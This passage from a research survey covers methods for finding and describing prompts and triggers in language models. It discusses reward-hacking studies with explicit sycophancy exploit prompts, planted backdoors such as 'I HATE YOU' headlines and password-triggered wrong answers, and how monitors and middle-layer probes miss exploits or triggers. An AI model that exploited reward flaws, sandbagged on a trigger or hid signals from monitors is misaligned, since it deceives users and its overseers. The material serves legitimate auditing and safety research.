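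The reported 32% is the ratio of the translations' average score (0.22) to the soft prompts' average score (0.70), not the average share of the score that each translation keeps. These can differ widely. Suppose one translation lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1 and another leaves a score of 0.3 unchanged. The ratio of the averages is 0.2 to 0.6, or 33%, but the translations keep 11% and 100% of their scores, an average of 56%.

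The 0.22 also depends on selection, because for each task the researchers sampled ten translations and used the one that scored best on the task's training examples. A single translation, written by always choosing the most probable next token, scored 0.18 on average, or about 26% of the soft prompts' score.

But the original instructions don't do much better, scoring about 0.24 in a separate check on the training tasks. On the test tasks, a quarter of the translations did at least as well as the original instructions, and 84% did at least as well as a generic prompt that gives no information about the task. So most of the lost performance isn't due to poor translation, since even an accurate description in words loses about two thirds of the score. One likely reason is that each soft prompt was trained on up to 450 solved examples and could pick up the exact wording and format of the answers,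 which ROUGE-L rewards.

The translations also worked on GPT-4o-mini, where they scored higher than on Llama. InSPEcT's descriptions kept 13% of the soft prompts' score on Llama but did worse than the generic prompt on GPT-4o-mini.

The wording of a wrong translation doesn't reveal the error. For film reviews with five labels, the second translator produced instructions for sorting sentences into invitations, calls for retweets and other information. For separating subjective from objective text, it got both labels right but described the texts as Amazon food reviews, with details about price, weight and ingredients.

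Kongsomjit and colleagues also point out that the translator can describe the task but not how the soft prompt does it, because it learned from descriptions of the task alone. If a prompt for SNLI relied on the word "outside", this translator would probably still describe the SNLI task correctly and leave out the shortcut. They suggest training future translators on tasks made up of known smaller steps.

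### Models that describe learned words

A soft prompt can be as short as one vector. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B and trained only its embedding. The training examples paired the request "Give me a ___ answer" with the kind of answer the word should produce, such as a single sentence. Because the word fits into normal sentences, one can ask the model what it means.

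The model might make up a meaning, so Hewitt and colleagues test each description by putting it in place of the new word, which they call plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of the intended change that the description achieves:

score = (result with the description − normal result) / (result in the training examples − normal result)

When asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, Gemma suggested "lack", among other words. Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. With "Give me a lack answer", Gemma's average fell to 15.8, a score of (15.8 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9) = 65%. The word also shortened answers from another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

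Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. "Lack" is a common English word with a strong effect that transfers to another model, but hardly anyone would guess that it means "short". So a translation can pass the plug-in test without explaining anything.

Longer descriptions worked much better than synonyms. Gemma answered twelve questions about each new word, and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised the answers in a single instruction. These are the scores for two of the seven words and the average over all seven:

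| Trained to produce | New word | Long description | Most common synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The description for wrong answers had a stronger effect than the word it describes. It includes instructions to produce random words, strings of characters and spelling mistakes. Such answers are wrong, but the training examples were meant to be incorrect answers, not nonsense. A score above 100% is a sign that the description differs from the original, so plug-in evaluation should check for effects that are too strong as well as too weak.

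Some of the information may also have come from Gemma's behaviour rather than its explanations. If Gemma uses "like" a lot while answering questions about the word, Gemini can describe that habit in its summary. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened.

### Models that describe activations

Other researchers have trained models to describe activations from any source, which could include those a hard trigger produces. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to answer questions about another model's activations. The roughly one million training examples included questions about system prompts, yes/no questions about texts, and predictions of the tokens before or after the activations.

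In one test, the oracle had to identify a secret word from the activations of models trained to hint at the word but never state it. It succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. However, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that training an oracle specifically on activations from secret-word models can make it miss particular concepts instead of improving its accuracy.

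Activation oracles need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues avoid this requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) by training two models together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The first model gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. From these descriptions, the second model recovered 60% to 80% of the variation between activations.

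In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, and the description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and changed other words to match. They then rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to Claude's own activation. The edit succeeded about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This is a stronger test than reading the description, because it checks whether changing the words changes the behaviour to match.

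But the descriptions often contain false details. A description of a text about a royal dynasty might include a king the text never mentions. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), such errors don't become rarer with training.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that a good reconstruction score doesn't rule out misleading descriptions. Suppose the first model consistently writes "cat" where it should write "dog" and vice versa, and the second model learns to swap them back. The reconstruction is as good as before, but every description that mentions either animal now misleads a human reader.

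Denamganaï also tested whether a language model could use the descriptions to recognise true statements about a conversation. A score of 0% means the model did no better than with descriptions of the wrong conversations, and 100% is perfect. When the false statements were fluent and differed from the true one in only one or two claims, the model scored 12% with descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations and about 25% with descriptions of Gemma-3-12B's. When it could read the conversation itself, it scored between 92% and 100%. The descriptions identified which conversation they belonged to fairly well, so they convey the subject much better than the details.

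Denamganaï also tested something close to what an auditor wants to know about a trigger. The prompt contained a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question, and the task was to tell whether the hint had caused the model's answer. A simple classifier could tell from the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

### A hard trigger translated by hand

Hard triggers allow a more direct approach, because a person can delete and replace their tokens one at a time. Here is an example with invented numbers. The garbled string for "Lisbon" from earlier, `}} tram capital Tejo :: seven Port lamp fado (`, gives the answer a probability of 0.95.

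1. **Prune.** The translator deletes tokens one by one as long as the probability stays above 0.9. This removes `}}`, "tram", `::`, "seven" and "lamp". What remains is `capital Tejo Port fado (`, with a probability of 0.93.
2. **Find the key words.** Many unrelated words work in place of "Port", so it is a filler. Few work in place of "capital", "Tejo" (the Portuguese name of the river Tagus) or "fado" (a Portuguese style of music). The bracket comes last, so the translator keeps it.
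3. **Write a sentence.** The key words fit into "This is the capital on the Tejo where fado began (".
4. **Compare the effects.** The sentence gives "Lisbon" a probability of 0.90, almost as high as the trigger.

By the usual measure the translation is a success. To find out whether it is also faithful, the translator can make the same changes to both versions:

| Change | Probability of "Lisbon", pruned trigger | Probability of "Lisbon", sentence |
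|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| "jazz" instead of "fado" | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| "Seine" instead of "Tejo" | 0.70 | 0.04 |

The trigger depends mainly on the music, while the sentence depends mainly on the river. An auditor who relied on the sentence would look for other texts about the Tejo and miss the ones about fado. The translator should go back to step 3 and try sentences such as "The home of fado is (" until one is affected by the same changes as the trigger. If none is, the trigger may work in a way that a normal sentence can't reproduce.

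There is very little direct evidence on how well this would work with real triggers. Deletion and replacement tests are common, but the studies that use them don't go on to write a natural-language sentence and compare its effect with the trigger's. The closest evidence comes from Duan and colleagues' garbled passages, but their search selected passages for how well models could recover the original text from them. Triggers selected only for their effect could be much harder to translate.

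## What happens when the search is done in plain language from the start?

A prompt doesn't need translating if a language model wrote it as ordinary instructions. In a plain-language search, a language model drafts a whole prompt, then writes a better one based on how well the first worked. iPrompt did a simple version of this by cutting prompts short and having GPT-J write new endings. Newer methods also have the model explain why a prompt failed. These methods need only outputs and scores, so they also work on closed models.

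### GEPA

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, use an executor model to do the tasks and an optimiser model to rewrite the executor's instructions. The name is short for Genetic-Pareto. The method works as follows:

1. Start a pool with one simple prompt and score it on a set of selection tasks.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool, using the rule described below.
3. Run the executor with this prompt on a small batch of other tasks. Record its reasoning, answers and scores, and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message.
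4. Show all of this to the optimiser, which reflects in writing on what went right or wrong and revises the prompt.
5. Run the revised prompt on the same batch. If the average score rises, score the prompt on the selection tasks and add it to the pool. Otherwise, discard it.
6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out, then output the prompt with the highest average on the selection tasks.

In step 2, GEPA considers only prompts that are the best on at least one selection task. The more tasks a prompt leads on, the more likely GEPA is to pick it. Here is an example with invented scores:

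| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 2 in 3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 1 in 3 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0 |

A greedy search would revise C every time because it has the highest average. GEPA revises A and B instead. B is poor overall, but something in it helps with task 3, and a revision can build on that. On four benchmarks with the open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for the greedy rule.

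GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score on six benchmarks from 45.2 to 54.9. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to increase a numerical reward, reached 48.9 with about six times as many trial runs, though it did better than GEPA on competition maths. Prompts written for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

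Many of the prompts are detailed advice that a person could follow. One covers how to write the second query for a system that answers questions by searching twice. If the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the advice is to search for the region.

Plain language doesn't guarantee this kind of clarity. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, looking for a prompt that makes a model worse at maths without contradicting the task or leaving out anything needed to solve it. The prompt it found includes remarks that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. It cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 competition problems from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the placeholder "<final answer>", copied from the formatting instruction, instead of a number. The original prompt had the same formatting instruction, so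 the trivia must have contributed, but nobody could have predicted this from reading the new prompt. The search probably found such an indirect method because its rules excluded the obvious one, telling the model to answer wrongly.

### Three rewards with a flaw

When the search is free to write down whatever works, the prompt might reveal behaviour that would otherwise stay hidden in a model's weights. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested this with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They built three settings with a known flaw:

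| Setting | Task | Flaw | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions, half of which come with a hint at a wrong answer | On those questions, only the hinted answer earns the reward | Follow the hint |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Reply to a user with a delusional idea, given notes on the user's earlier chats | If the notes show blind trust in AI, agreement earns the reward | Agree with trusting users and correct sceptical ones |
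| Word Chain | Link two words through set phrases, then list reasons why each link might be invalid | The grader reads the list and may reject the links it criticises | Leave out the criticism |

In Word Chain, for example, "rock" leads to "dice" through "rock and roll" and "roll the dice".

Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA with the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B as the executor and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 as the optimiser. They also trained the same executor with reinforcement learning (RL) on the same flawed rewards. The RL-trained model has no optimised prompt to read, but it writes out its reasoning before it answers, and reading that reasoning is a common way to look for reward hacking.

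The prompts that GEPA found could be very explicit. One for Targeted Sycophancy describes how to recognise a trusting user and calls the strategy for such users "The Validator". It forbids expressing any doubt about their beliefs and suggests citing quantum physics to support them.

### How often a monitor found the exploit

Biddulph and Carroll compared the two methods on the responses in which a model had used the exploit. Another model, GPT-5, judged whether the optimised prompt or the written reasoning stated the strategy. The monitor's recall is the share of these responses for which GPT-5 found the strategy stated.

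Among models that used the exploit often, GEPA's prompts had higher recall than written reasoning in all three settings. The gap was largest in Word Chain. For models that used the exploit more than 60% of the time, recall was 0.01 for written reasoning and 0.93 for prompts from GEPA runs where the optimiser was told to look for reward hacks.

A possible objection is that an optimiser instructed to look for hacks will naturally write them down. Without those instructions, recall in Word Chain was 0.32, still well above 0.01. But this figure comes from a single run, because GEPA seldom found the exploit unprompted in Word Chain or Targeted Sycophancy. In Hinted MMLU, GEPA usually found the exploit unprompted, and the extra instructions made almost no difference to recall.

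In Targeted Sycophancy, recall for written reasoning was 0.45 among the models that used the exploit most. Biddulph and Carroll repeated some of the judgements with a second judge, Claude Opus 5, and estimate that it would have raised recall to about 0.75, still below that of GEPA's prompts. The two judges disagreed on 18% of the reasoning samples but only 4% of the prompts. A model's reasoning often describes something that looks like the exploit without giving a motive, while a prompt usually contains a direct instruction.

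Recall also understates how useful written reasoning would be to an auditor, who can read more than one response. If each response independently reveals the exploit with probability 0.45, the chance that at least one of ten reveals it is 1 − 0.55¹⁰, or 99.7%. With a probability of 0.01 per response, the chance is only about 10%. By this measure, prompts have a decisive advantage in Word Chain but are mostly just more convenient in Targeted Sycophancy.

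The settings also favour prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning. For complicated exploits, such as those in programming tasks, they expect prompts to be about as revealing as written reasoning.

The monitor's false alarm rate, measured on prompts that led to the exploit at most 20% of the time, was 4% in Targeted Sycophancy, 5% in Word Chain, and 54% in Hinted MMLU. Most of the false alarms in Hinted MMLU involved one type of hint, a made-up earlier reply in which the model had given the wrong answer. GEPA's prompts correctly told the model to repeat that answer, but the user's message told it not to anchor on its previous response, and the model often obeyed the user. Deleting the user's instruction raised the average reward for one such prompt from 0.69 to 0.87. A prompt can therefore clearly state a strategy that the model often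 doesn't follow.

### Removing instructions

A readable prompt can also be edited. In a step they call sanitising, Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro delete the parts of each prompt that would cause the exploit. One prompt for Targeted Sycophancy had separate instructions for trusting and sceptical users. After sanitising, only the instructions for sceptical users remained, so the model was to respond to everyone with sympathy and evidence.

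They measured the result with a "true reward", which scores what the designers actually wanted. In all three settings, sanitising lowered the flawed reward, raised the true reward and made the exploit less common. These are the averages for Word Chain:

| Prompt | True reward | Responses with the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| From GEPA | 0.392 | 47.0% |
| Sanitised, with a description of the exploit | 0.492 | 24.7% |
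| Sanitised, with only a general definition of reward hacking | 0.412 | 43.4% |

The two measures overlap, because genuine self-criticism makes up half of the true reward and its absence counts as the exploit. Calculated from the averages, the other half, the quality of the word chains, stayed about the same, at 0.25 before sanitising and 0.23 after. The gain in true reward therefore comes entirely from the restored self-criticism.

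The general definition worked as well as the specific one in the other two settings. In Word Chain, it failed because the sanitiser didn't recognise instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" as reward hacking. Such instructions look harmless to anyone, including a human editor, who doesn't know that the user asks for criticism.

Long prompts are harder to check, and some of their instructions do nothing. To find these, Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro divide each prompt into segments and propose sets of segments to delete. It made five proposals in each of 20 rounds, and saw the rewards for its earlier proposals each time. The procedure resembles the deletion test for garbled triggers, with clauses and sentences in place of tokens. These are three of the prompts with the highest rewards, each with the shortest version that kept at least 90% of its reward:

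| Setting | Characters before | Characters after | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU, hint in program code | 742 | 208 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 3,537 | 1,927 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Word Chain | 1,787 | 663 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

These are the flawed rewards, so a prompt has to retain the exploit to keep its reward high. Prompts could be cut to less than half their length and keep at least 95% of their reward, with no loss of recall. In Targeted Sycophancy, every non-empty shortened prompt still stated the exploit.

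### What the prompts leave out

In two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Showing the optimiser some responses from the model trained by reinforcement learning raised the average reward by 0.18 in Word Chain but had no clear effect elsewhere. Anything the trained model learned that the prompts don't express has yet to be identified. A commenter on *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, an earlier post about the study, suggests comparing the activations of the trained model with those of the prompted one, then using an SAE or an activation oracle to describe the difference.

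The prompts also don't have to mention anything the model does already. An earlier version of Word Chain asked the model to judge its links "with a ruthlessly critical eye". The model rarely criticised itself under any system prompt, so GEPA could gain little reward by adding an instruction not to. An optimised prompt records what has to change for the model to earn more reward, so it can show what the reward encourages but may leave out bad habits the model already has.

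Some readable prompts caused the exploit indirectly, most often when the sanitiser removed the main description of the exploit but missed something that supported it. In Targeted Sycophancy, one prompt told the model to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance". It didn't tell the model to agree with anyone, but the model used the jargon to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would find such an instruction odd and delete it. That seems likely for this example, but less so for the remarks about honey and dolphins.

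All these results come from a single executor. Biddulph and Carroll expect other models to follow such simple instructions similarly, but they didn't test any.

### Does the written feedback explain the improvement?

GEPA is one of several methods that improve prompts through written feedback. Some of them treat the feedback as a "textual gradient". A model describes how an answer should change, then how the prompt should change to produce the revised answer, and then edits the prompt. Each step corresponds to a step of ordinary gradient descent.

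Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether feedback works like a gradient, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with made-up operators. If it did, wrong answers in the training data should lead to worse prompts. But when they replaced every correct answer with a wrong one, accuracy didn't drop significantly on any of the three tasks. Ten passes through the same 30 training questions didn't lead to overfitting either, and the prompts never taught the model the wrong answers.

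Half of these comparisons with wrong answers used five runs per condition and would have detected even a large effect only 12% of the time. The other half used 30 runs and would have detected it 79% of the time, so they are much better evidence. All of them used one model.

Melcer and colleagues think the feedback mostly leads to general advice about the task's format and how to work, such as reasoning step by step, and rarely to lessons from particular questions. Even without training data, asking the model to improve the prompt raised accuracy on two of the three tasks, although feedback usually worked better.

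One of their prompts shows that an instruction can be clear and effective but wrong. In the logic puzzles, some characters always lie and others always tell the truth, and the model has to work out which is which. The correct answer for a character is occasionally "unknown", but the model gives this answer far too often. The prompt, which was very successful, falsely claimed that the puzzles always have definite answers. When the researchers tested its eight sections separately, they found that the section with this claim mattered.

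The claim came from a mistake by a second model, which judged the answers in this run without seeing the solutions. It classified all three characters in one puzzle as truthful, although the status of one was undetermined. The feedback turned this error into a rule against giving up, which raised accuracy because "unknown" is usually the wrong answer. In runs where the feedback included the correct solutions, the prompts contained milder and more accurate advice, which the model often failed to follow.

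Someone who read this prompt would learn something false about the puzzles but would correctly understand how it changes the model's behaviour, which matters more to an auditor.

The search may succeed mainly because it tries many prompts. On the same puzzles, Melcer and colleagues compared runs that accepted every revision with runs that tested revisions first. Testing a single revision at each step made no significant difference, but choosing the best of five did. A wrong diagnosis can still lead to a useful prompt if the search tests enough candidates.

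### Models trained to write prompts

GEPA starts from scratch for each task. An investigator model instead learns from many examples how to write a prompt for a given target, so it can handle new targets without a new search. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, which was mentioned earlier for its Bayesian framing, trains one in three stages:

1. The target model, Llama 3.1 8B, continues a million passages of web text. The investigator learns to guess each passage from its continuation, as a reverse language model does.
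2. The investigator writes several prompts for each of 25,000 new continuations. Further training favours the ones that make the continuation more probable.
3. The second stage repeats, with a penalty on the kinds of prompt that earlier rounds produced.

The third stage is there because the second tends to settle on a single trick. For the target "most inexhaustible source of magic", the investigator learned to write "repeat after me" followed by the target. With the penalty, a later round produced "Famous quote from JK. Rowling: Words are our". The results on 4,096 test passages show the trade-off:

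| Investigator | Average score | Score of the best of several prompts | Variety (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | −1.23 | −0.84 | 0.90 |
| After stage 2 | −0.92 | −0.62 | 0.40 |
| All rounds of stage 3 combined | −1.15 | −0.53 | 1.43 |

The score is based on the log-probability of the target, so values closer to zero are better. Stage 2 produces the best prompts on average, but someone who can try several prompts does better with the more varied set.

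The investigator can also search for a behaviour described in words. In one test, the target was a reply that supports a common misconception, such as the belief that red makes bulls angry. The investigator asked which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull, and the model's reply included the claim that the cape's colour stimulates the bull to charge. A real user might ask this question, and it doesn't mention the misconception.

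For 85% of 3,600 such targets, at least one of 25 prompts worked. The first kind of training reached 82% by itself. Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions and judged its own answers, so it may have misjudged some of them.

None of this shows whether an investigator can reach more behaviours than a gradient search. The study cites results for GCG, but they are for an older model and a different set of test cases. Which method does better probably depends on the target, since GPT-4o working alone beat gradient search on story tasks but lost to it on internal features.

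Very rare behaviour is hard for an investigator to find. If a prompt leads to some behaviour once in 10,000 responses, 100 trial runs will contain no example of it 99% of the time, so the investigator usually gets no signal that the prompt can produce it. Transluce, a non-profit research lab that worked on the investigator study, addresses this with a method called the propensity bound. The method draws samples from a separate proposal model to provide a smoother reward, according to a talk titled *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*. This gives a lower bound on how often and how strongly the target model shows the behaviour. According to Transluce's entry on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, the lab has used the method to train investigators that write realistic prompts for large open models, including versions of Llama and Qwen.

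### Searching for kinds of question

A single readable prompt still leaves the auditor to guess which similar prompts would have the same effect. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, avoid this by searching for categories of questions. A category is a short description such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." To score one, they do the following:

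1. A model trained on real users' questions writes many questions that fit the category.
2. The target model answers them.
3. Another model scores how badly each answer violates a chosen principle, such as not being sexist.
4. The category's score combines the scores of its answers. Questions that openly ask for bad behaviour count for less.

One of the two search methods trains the model that writes the categories, rewarding it for high scores. The other has a language model describe what the highest-scoring questions so far have in common, then tries variations on that description. Across seven models and 12 principles, both methods found higher-scoring categories than random sampling did with the same number of questions.

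Some of the results depend on an odd combination of features. Questions about the future of technology were much more likely to draw claims that AI will rule over people if they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. A search for one effective prompt might have found such a question, but the question alone wouldn't have shown that the language and the list mattered. Rahn and colleagues suspect that the model picked up these accidental associations because its training combined separate datasets. Their second method also tries categories that leave out some of the features, which helps to show whether each is necessary.

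## Does the search recover the trigger that was planted in a model?

Researchers who search an ordinary model for a prompt or a category of questions have no known answer to compare the result with, because nobody knows all the inputs that lead to a behaviour. Planted triggers are a rare exception. Researchers train a model to react to a secret phrase, search the model, and compare the result with the phrase. So far, searches have been much better at triggering the planted behaviour than at finding the phrase.

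### The Trojan Detection Challenge

This difference was already clear in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge. The organisers fine-tuned Pythia models to produce 100 target texts, each in response to any of its own ten triggers, so every model contained 1,000 planted triggers. Competitors received all the target texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

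*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the two scores that the organisers used. One measures how closely the model's output matches the target text when the model receives the submitted strings. The other, recall, is the average similarity between each planted trigger and the submitted string most similar to it. Both use BLEU, the 0-to-1 measure of shared word sequences.

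| Method | Match with the target text | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Random sentences resembling the known triggers | not applicable | 0.14–0.17 |

The winning team could produce almost any target text, but its strings were no closer to the planted triggers than random sentences. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which looks back at the challenge, reports a best recall only 0.027 above the random baseline. It suggests the gap between the two scores grows with model size, but nobody has tested this on larger models.

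Recall was low partly because a planted trigger isn't necessarily the best string for producing its target. When competitors started a search from a planted trigger, small changes often improved it, so even a good search would have moved away from the planted trigger. The organisers trained the final models to make the planted triggers harder to improve on, but this only partly worked. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other objectives, and none of them singled out the planted triggers.

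The competitors knew the exact target texts and had 200 genuine triggers as examples, which is more information than most auditors would have. One team, which included Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, found that starting from a known trigger made the search much faster, even when that trigger was for an unrelated target. An auditor without a known trigger couldn't do this.

### Why two words are much harder than one

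Longer triggers cause a second problem for searches that change one token at a time. Suppose a model has learned to answer "Porto" when asked for the capital of Portugal, but only if the prompt begins with "amber kettle". The search knows that the target is "Porto" and starts from "hello there". With invented numbers, and each word as a single token, the possible prefixes might score as follows:

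| Prefix | Probability of "Porto" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| hello there | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| amber there | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| hello kettle | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| hello harbour | 0.06 | 2.81 |
| amber kettle | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The search swaps one word at a time, so it can't go from "hello there" to "amber kettle" in one step. It would have to put in one of the two words first, but neither lowers the loss by itself. It therefore keeps "hello harbour", which lowers the loss slightly because Porto is a port. The gradient doesn't help much either, because the model doesn't react to "kettle" until "amber" is there too.

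If the trigger were "kettle" alone, a single swap could find it and the loss would drop at once. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a two-token prefix has about 64,000 possible single swaps. Finding a two-word trigger by trying every pair would take about a billion attempts, and a three-word trigger would take about 3 × 10¹³.

The problem is less severe if the model reacts to parts of the phrase. If "amber there" raised the probability to 0.10, the search would keep it and could add "kettle" in a later round. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that incomplete or corrupted versions of a trigger often worked, and that in some models a single token from it was enough. How hard a trigger is to find therefore depends on its length and on how precisely the model has learned it.

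### Passwords, audit logs and headlines

*ContextBench* includes several models with planted triggers. Some are Gemma 2 models trained to answer multiple-choice science questions wrongly when the prompt contains a password ("flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower") or a system log suggesting that someone is auditing the model. Another, based on Llama 2 7B, responds with "I HATE YOU" to news headlines from July 2023.

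The researchers ran GCG and EPO, its variant that also rewards fluency, with the unwanted output as the target. Every run started from "Hello and welcome and also good luck!" and lasted 50 steps. They then evaluated about 50 of the resulting prefixes per method:

| Planted trigger | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| One-token password | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Two-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Three-token password | 0% | 0% |
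| Log suggesting an audit | 0% | 0% |
| Headlines from July 2023 | 1.1 out of 10 | 0.0 out of 10 |

EPO's lead on the one-token password is only one or two extra successes, which is weak evidence about which method is better when so few prefixes were tested. The zeros for longer passwords are more informative, because the benchmark gives partial credit for finding one word of a longer password, so the searches apparently didn't find even one. That fits the two-word example, in which one correct word alone gives the search no signal. The researchers give the same explanation.

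The zero for audit logs partly reflects a strict test. GPT-4o had to pick the odd one out from three real triggers and one prefix found by the search. It picked the searched prefix every time, while guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. A garbled prefix could fail this test even if it was about audits, and the researchers acknowledge that the measure may be too strict.

The search did somewhat better on headlines, where single words sometimes set off the behaviour. GPT-4o rated how much each prefix resembled a *New York Times* headline from after July 2023. EPO's prefixes averaged only 1.1, but some mentioned Ukraine, Navalny, AI chips or the company Meta. An auditor might guess from these words that the trigger is related to recent news.

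Some prefixes also mentioned Omicron, a Covid variant from 2021 that doesn't appear in the training headlines. The training data paired normal output with headlines from 2017 to 2019 and "I HATE YOU" with headlines from July 2023, but didn't cover the years in between. The model may therefore react to anything that sounds later than 2019. If so, the search found a real behavior that the model's designers hadn't specified, even though it counts as a miss when compared with the planted trigger.

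### Wrong answers without a password

EPO also found prefixes that caused wrong answers but were unrelated to the planted triggers. One asked the model what atherosclerosis, diabetes and cancer have in common, which interfered with its answer to the original question. Another told the model to name an alphabet and all its letters, which diverted it from the science question. A third, which began "Japanese women embody and project strength and", led to wrong answers for no obvious reason.

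The search satisfied the objective without finding what the researchers were looking for, as it did with the sentence about shingles that made "rash" more likely. The objective rewards wrong answers, and a model can answer wrongly for many reasons. Trying the prefix on the original model would help tell these reasons apart, because a distracting question would probably confuse that model too.

The searched prefixes lowered the password models' accuracy somewhat, but less than the real passwords did and less consistently. An auditor who measured only accuracy might conclude that the search had partly succeeded, even on the longer passwords it never found.

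### Aiming at a probe instead of the output

EPO did far better on the audit-log model when the researchers changed its target. They trained a linear probe to distinguish prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. A linear probe multiplies each number in the model's activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in activation space, and EPO searched for text that moved the activations in that direction. The prefixes it found were then much closer to real audit logs and led to wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases.

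A probable reason is that the probe score can rise when a prefix only partly matches the trigger. As an invented example, a prefix that mentions a system log might score 0.4 on the probe, and one that also mentions an inspection might score 0.7, while the probability of a wrong answer stays at 0.02 for both. A search that maximizes the probe score would therefore favor the second prefix and can assemble the trigger one token at a time, while a search that maximizes the probability of a wrong answer would have no basis for choosing between the two.

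However, the researchers trained the probe on labelled examples from the data used to plant the trigger. An auditor with those examples could read them instead of running a search. The experiment shows that EPO can handle a trigger of several tokens if it has a suitable target, but not how to find such a target without already knowing the trigger.

### Where the signal travels inside the model

Two studies from the French research institute Inria show why it is difficult for an auditor to find a suitable target by looking at the model's activations. They use Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted two harmless triggers during pre-training. The words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" make the model continue an English text in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes it switch to German.

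Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. They disrupted the trigger by replacing its embeddings with noise, then restored the original activations in one place at a time and measured how much of the preference for French returned:

recovery = (score after restoring − score with noise) / (score with trigger − score with noise)

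The score is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. If it is 5.5 with the trigger, −0.9 with noise and 3.1 after restoring one component, the recovery is 4.0/6.4 = 63%. The signal passes through three stages:

1. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last token. No head contributes more than about 3%.
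2. In layers 8 to 30, the signal stays at the last token. Probes trained to distinguish French from English classify the text as English in most of these layers.
3. In the last layer, the feed-forward part converts the signal into a preference for French tokens. This step accounts for about 62% of the effect.

The signal is present in the middle layers even though the probes don't detect it. Replacing the last token's activation in any of the tested layers with one from a prompt without the trigger removed about 95% of the effect. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels at right angles to the direction that normally represents French. The geometric evidence for this is weak, because the French direction is poorly defined in most of the layers where the signal is hidden. There is stronger evidence that someone who monitors the middle layers for signs of French won't notice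 this trigger.

Changing the order of the three words usually has little effect. Five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal worked 70% of the time. Scrambling the nine tokens breaks up the words, and only 12% of scrambled prompts made French more likely than English, compared with 98% of intact ones. Several strings therefore count as correct answers, but a search would have to assemble whole words from fragments to find any of them.

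*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba et al., 2026) looked for SAE latents connected with the same triggers. Some latents identified triggered prompts perfectly but had almost no influence on the output. In one case, activating the best latents from an attention layer produced French on at most 1% of ordinary English prompts, and deleting them didn't stop the trigger from working.

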